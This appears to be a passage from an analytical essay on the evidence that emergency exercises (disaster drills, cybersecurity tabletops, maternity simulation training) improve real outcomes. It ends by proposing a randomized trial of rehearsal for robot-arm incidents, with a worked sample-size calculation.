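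In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana spent five days rehearsing their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They recognized that many residents would have no way to leave the city. When Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, the transport plans were still unfinished, and tens of thousands of people were stranded. A US House committee later concluded that officials had only partly implemented the lessons from the exercise.

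In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise about an influenza pandemic. The government concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and that social care was one of the weak points. The public inquiry into COVID-19 later heard that the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by the time the pandemic arrived. Completing all 22 might still have left the country badly prepared, because COVID-19 spreads differently from influenza.

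Pam and Cygnus show that an exercise can identify the right problem in time and still change too little. But these cases are famous because a disaster followed, so they can't show how often organizations act on what they learn. Few people hear about it when officials ignore a lesson and nothing happens, or when they fix a problem and prevent a disaster.

A warehouse can measure whether an exercise led to fixes more easily than a government can. Three months after the exercise, someone who didn't assign the fixes can check each one on the warehouse floor. If staff have finished four of the ten fixes listed in the after-action report, the exercise has so far produced 40% of the planned improvements.

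### Doing better in the next exercise

Evidence for the third outcome comes from a randomized Dutch trial in maternity care, *Effect of obstetric team training on team performance and medical technical skills*. Teams from some hospitals trained together in a simulation centre, and teams from others did not. In later simulated emergencies, the trained teams had a median teamwork score of 7.5, against 6.0 for the untrained teams, and followed the correct procedure in 83% of cases, compared with 46%. Because hospitals were assigned to training at random, the training is the most likely explanation for the differences.

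There is much less evidence from cybersecurity. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers on tabletop exercises in computing and engineering and reviewed the 14 that met their criteria. Three of the 14 dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those offered a structured method, in which observers score whether a team's actions are timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions and participants' comments, but none reported a specific research method for doing so.

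The review covered a single database and stopped adding papers in July 2023. Later work has collected better data, but still from exercises rather than real incidents. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed five sessions with 76 people, mostly students, in 23 teams. Each team had up to 18 key tasks, such as investigating a suspicious connection or drafting a public statement.

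The researchers asked whether teams did the kind of thinking each task required. They sorted the teams' emails into six levels, from acknowledging a message to creating something new, and compared the highest level in the emails with the level the task required. An exact match scored 0, a neighbouring level scored 1 and a larger gap scored 2. Each extra point was associated with 35% lower odds of completing the task (odds ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90).

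For example, suppose a team completes 80% of the tasks where its emails match the required level, which is odds of 4 to 1. With a one-point gap, the odds would fall to 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, or about 72% of tasks completed. With a two-point gap, the team would complete about 63%.

The difference is noticeable, but the factors in the model, including the gap, explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The scoring is also debatable, because the researchers gave the largest gap to the fifth of records that contained no email, although some of the tasks, such as blocking an internet address, didn't require an email.

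A separate model that used the text of the emails and the log of each team's actions predicted success much better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time. A facilitator could use such a model to spot a struggling team. But Borchers and colleagues didn't follow anyone after the exercise, so their study can't show that helping the team at that moment would make it better at handling a real break-in.

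### The Manchester Arena bombing

To study a real response, researchers need an incident that happens soon after an exercise, in the same place and involving some of the same people. This happened in Manchester in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health workers, mostly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals responded in real time to an imaginary attack on Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

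Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise with 50 who had not:

| Average rating | Exercise | No exercise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
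| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Their organization's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
| Their organization's communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the exercises had no effect. Across 18 such measures, the only significant difference was in how well people thought their own training had prepared them. The survey therefore supports the first outcome but does not settle the fourth.

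The exercises may still have had a modest benefit. Based on the published averages, the true difference in how people rated their own response could plausibly be anywhere from −0.23 to +0.47 points. Both groups also worked side by side that night, and one interviewee recalled colleagues saying they were glad that someone who knew what to do was there. If rehearsed staff helped everyone around them, both groups would have done better, and comparing them would not reveal that benefit.

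The 21 interviews give stronger evidence because some interviewees traced decisions to an exercise. The region had been developing a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. Socrates had shown that hospitals could manage those numbers, and one interviewee said this was why the region dared to use the plan on the night. The plan meant ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Another interviewee had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercise and the attack.

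Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings by calling them "strong objective evidence". The accounts come from volunteers recalling, several months later, a response that had gone fairly well, and nobody compared patients' outcomes with those from a similar attack where responders hadn't rehearsed. Still, the decision to use an unfinished plan is a specific event, and it's hard to see why the region would have trusted that plan without testing it.

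Of the 20 respondents who had attended only the operations-based exercise, Socrates, 19 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop exercise, Elsa. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, and commanders may have needed different things from an exercise than the staff treating patients. Still, the gap suggests that hospital workers valued practising their own tasks.

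How recently the exercise had taken place may also have mattered. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, found her action card and "fell into training mode". She didn't know whether that would have happened six months after the exercise.

### Breach costs and insurance claims

In cybersecurity, vendors most often quote figures from comparisons between companies. IBM's 2023 *Cost of a Data Breach* report put the average cost of a breach $1.49 million lower at organizations with a high level of incident response planning and testing than at those with a low level. The insurance broker Marsh has published similar correlations between its clients' answers to security questionnaires and their claims.

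Such figures concern the fourth outcome, but they can't show that rehearsal caused it. A well-run company is more likely to hold exercises, but also to keep backups, install security updates and employ enough staff. Each of those other practices would lower the cost of a breach even if the exercises achieved nothing.

Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, where a breach costs $3 million, and 100 badly run ones, where it costs $5 million. Rehearsal has no effect on either group, but 80 of the well-run companies rehearse and only 20 of the badly run ones do:

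| | Well run | Badly run | Average breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse | 80 | 20 | $3.4 million |
| Don't rehearse | 20 | 80 | $4.6 million |

Companies that rehearse pay $1.2 million less per breach, entirely because they are better run. Comparing only companies with similar budgets and security measures would help separate the effect of rehearsal from that of good management, but careful managers also do many things that no questionnaire covers.

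IBM's figure also combines planning with testing, so a company that wrote its first response plan and then rehearsed it could not tell which had saved money.

### Emergency drills in maternity wards

Medicine has the best outcome data, because even a rare complication recurs often enough in a large hospital for researchers to count the results. One example is shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have to free the baby quickly, and the birth can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm.

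Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, compared births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol before and after it made simulation training mandatory. Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2016), in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, later added a third period. Staff practised the manoeuvres for 30 minutes as part of a one-day course on emergencies. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of this type of course, give the number of births, from which the last row follows:

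| | 1996–99, before training | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 15,908 | 13,117 | 17,073 |
| Cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognized manoeuvre | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Brachial plexus injuries | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| Injuries per 100 cases | 7.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Injuries per 10,000 births | 15.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Other publications give higher starting rates for the same 324 cases. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* cites 9.3% and Papageorgiou and colleagues cite 12.0%, possibly because the publications count different injuries. In all versions, the rate fell greatly after training began.

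In each of the first two periods in the table, staff diagnosed shoulder dystocia in about 2% of births. The injury rate therefore fell by about 70% between those periods whether measured per case or per birth. In the third period, staff diagnosed it in 3.3% of births, probably because trained staff recognized milder cases. Including milder cases lowers the injury rate per case even if outcomes do not improve. The injury rate per birth barely changed after 2004.

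The same problem arose in Hannover, Germany, where diagnoses almost doubled after training, from 0.27% to 0.50% of vaginal births. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* reports that injuries fell from seven in 48 cases to one in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if a hospital starts training because of an unusually bad year, since the next year tends to be better anyway. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries*, describe a programme in Texas that followed concern about rising injuries in 2023. Births with shoulder dystocia and an injury then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, but the change was not statistically significant.

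### What the randomized trials found

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems, and their results are less encouraging. The largest tested the Bristol course in 12 Scottish maternity units. *THISTLE*, the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which all units receive the training in random order. Three groups of four units were due to start six months apart, so researchers could compare trained and untrained units over the same period.

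The trial measured the share of babies with a low score five minutes after birth on the Apgar test, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. In Bristol, that share had roughly halved after training, from 0.86% to 0.44%. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that in Scotland it rose from 1.32% to 1.59% across 87,204 births. Because the share may have been rising anyway, they adjusted for the trend over time. When they counted training from each unit's planned starting date, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training, but the confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher. They found no difference when they used the actual starting date.

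Papageorgiou and colleagues list this trial under "worsened outcomes", although the adjusted results show no clear effect in either direction. Their own hospital uses the course, and they argue that it works if hospitals deliver it faithfully. But two of the Scottish units never ran it, and several left out the session on shoulder dystocia. The trial is therefore a good test of what happens when a health service tells busy hospitals to adopt a course, but it can't show much about what that session can do.

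A Dutch trial of one-day team training in a simulation centre had mixed results. *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues) found no significant reduction in a combined measure of complications. Injuries from shoulder dystocia halved, but the confidence interval ran from a 75% to a 1% reduction, so the result was barely significant. Trained hospitals also gave large blood transfusions more often. The researchers attributed this to the more active treatment the course encouraged, not to patients being worse off.

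Another Dutch trial, *Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention*, tested training adapted from aviation in teamwork and structured communication. Five hospitals and nearby midwifery practices held 49 sessions for 465 staff. Among 8,123 women, the training had no measurable effect on harm to mothers or babies.

*Multi-professional simulation-based team training*, a review of trials by Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, concludes that simulation training may improve how maternity teams perform and might improve some outcomes for patients, but that high-certainty evidence is lacking. A broader review, which Papageorgiou and colleagues summarize, covered 11 trials of emergency training with about 2,000 health workers and more than 300,000 patients. The reviewers were very uncertain whether the training reduced injury or illness.

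Together, the medical studies reasonably support repeated practice of one specific physical skill that staff had often failed to use. Before training, staff used no recognized manoeuvre in more than half the dystocia cases in Bristol, so there was much room for improvement. The evidence for general team training is weaker.

### What carries over to a discussion

A tabletop exercise has no equivalent of the midwives' 30 minutes of hands-on practice. The maternity results therefore support the physical drills in the warehouse, but they are only indirect evidence for the discussion beforehand.

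Some of what makes a team effective can be practised in a discussion. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a study of 19 maternity teams who treated a simulated patient having seizures. The faster teams declared the emergency earlier and more often used closed-loop communication, in which the person who receives an instruction repeats it and confirms when it's done. In a tabletop exercise, the incident lead can practise both skills by declaring the emergency aloud and having each player confirm their task.

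In the same 19 teams, members' scores on a knowledge test did not predict how quickly the team worked, so a warehouse should be wary of an exercise that mainly checks whether people can recite the plan. Employees at Ajin entered a robot cell without locks even though they had a written procedure.

Manchester is the best example in support of discussion-based exercises. Tabletop exercises suit decisions that depend on a shared plan, such as how many patients each hospital takes or who may restart twelve robot arms. If nobody makes these decisions beforehand, people have to negotiate them during the incident. However, the Manchester region gained confidence in its plan mostly from the operations-based exercise.

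The medical evidence also suggests repeating exercises more than once a year. The effect of the Dutch one-day course appeared to fade after about three months. In an economic model based on the trial, one refresher session prevented about eight poor outcomes per 1,000 deliveries, and three prevented about 11. These modelled estimates are weaker evidence than a count of patients. A decision written into a plan should also last longer than a manual skill, but staff turnover could still undo the benefit of an exercise. If a third of the warehouse's workers leave each year, about a third of those on shift a year after an exercise will never have attended one.

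### Could exercises create false confidence?

Critics worry that an exercise can be worse than none if it makes an organization more confident without making it more skilled. A team may work through a scenario that its own managers wrote, reach a sensible ending and go home reassured. The managers may then postpone buying better sensors because they believe the company has tested its response.

Some of the evidence supports the objection that rehearsal can raise confidence without improving performance. Health workers in Manchester who had rehearsed felt better trained but didn't rate their own response significantly higher, and the management students in the EduSOC study showed a similar mismatch between confidence and test scores. Tabletop exercises are especially open to this objection because participants only have to say "I would download the log", while a real download takes time and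 can fail.

One reply is that confidence is sometimes justified and useful. Manchester's hospitals used a better plan because testing had given them confidence in it. A shift supervisor who is sure of her authority to stop twelve robot arms will probably stop them sooner than one who expects a reprimand.

Defenders can also point out that organizations that don't rehearse may be just as overconfident. An untested plan looks complete on paper, and most of the organizations in ISACA's survey had never run an AI incident exercise. For them, a session in which nobody can find the supplier's phone number would probably reduce unwarranted confidence.

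These replies work only if the exercise can embarrass people. A company can check this by comparing players' confidence with the results. Before staff try to retrieve ten records, each player writes down the chance that they will retrieve each one. If the predictions average 80% and the staff retrieve five of the ten, the team is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The company can repeat the check with different records at the next exercise. If the gap has grown, the critics are right about that team.

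Exercises are most worrying when a company uses them as proof for someone else, such as an insurer, a customer or a board of directors, because managers who need a good result have a reason to choose an easy scenario. An insurer would learn more by asking what went wrong in the last exercise and what the company still hasn't fixed than by asking whether it held one.

### A trial for robot incidents

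None of the studies above measured how a team handled a faulty AI model or a dangerous robot. RAND's exercises recorded what players would recommend, but there were no real outcomes to compare those recommendations with. The Cruise investigation examined one company's response in detail but had no similar company with better rehearsed staff for comparison.

A trial could provide the missing comparison. Suppose 72 companies with robot arms each enter one response team, and 36 of the teams are randomly assigned to a two-hour tabletop exercise, followed by a month to fix the problems it reveals. The other 36 spend two hours reading and correcting their plan, and get the exercise after the trial ends. If the second group did nothing during the trial, it would be impossible to distinguish the effect of rehearsal from the effect of spending time on the plan.

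Three months later, evaluators stage a functional exercise at each company, without warning the players and with nobody within reach of the robot arms. The cause of the simulated incident has to be new to both groups, or the trial would only test whether people remember the first scenario. The evaluators shouldn't know which teams have rehearsed. They measure containment time, which runs from the first abnormal movement in the robot's log until staff have stopped every arm that could be affected.

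Suppose unrehearsed teams take 30 minutes on average, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 20. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams differ, is 15 minutes, the number of teams in each group is:

n = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (30 − 20)² ≈ 35.3

That rounds up to 36. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means a trial of this size would miss a true ten-minute improvement one time in five.

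The number is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Teams in each group |
|---|---|
| Fall of 10 minutes, standard deviation of 15 | 36 |
| Fall of only 5 minutes | 142 |
| Standard deviation of 20 minutes | 63 |
| Three similar teams from each company | 51 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between teams in the same company. These teams share managers and equipment, so a second team from the same company adds less information than a team from another company. The trial should also assign whole companies to one group or the other, because rehearsed staff may help their unrehearsed colleagues, as they seem to have done in Manchester.

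If the 72 teams showed a ten-minute difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17 minutes. That would be good evidence that rehearsal helps, but only a rough estimate of how much. A few teams that take three hours could distort the averages, so the researchers should decide in advance how to handle very long times.

The evaluators should include a harmless event, such as a robot arm pausing for a scheduled calibration, and count how many teams shut down the warehouse, so that teams can't score well just by stopping everything. They should also record which fixes each company made and who attended the exercise. In Scotland, the researchers couldn't determine what share of each unit's staff had taken the course, which made the null result harder to interpret.

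Even a successful trial of this kind would establish only the third outcome. To establish the fourth, the researchers would have to keep following the companies and wait for real incidents. If each company had one serious incident every two years on average, and incidents occurred at random, about 37% of the companies would have none in a two-year period. The trial would then need about 57 companies in each group for 36 of them to have a real incident response to measure.

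The researchers would also have to avoid the counting problem from the maternity wards. Rehearsed staff may report minor incidents that others ignore, and minor incidents are quicker to contain, so the average containment time would fall even if serious incidents took just as long. The researchers could prevent this by counting incidents from the robots' logs, using a rule set before the trial.

An insurer may be in the best position to run the longer study. It could offer free exercises to a random half of its customers that use robots, then compare claims between the two halves, including those from customers who declined the offer. The random split would rule out an explanation that the published correlations leave open, which is that better-run companies are more likely to rehearse.
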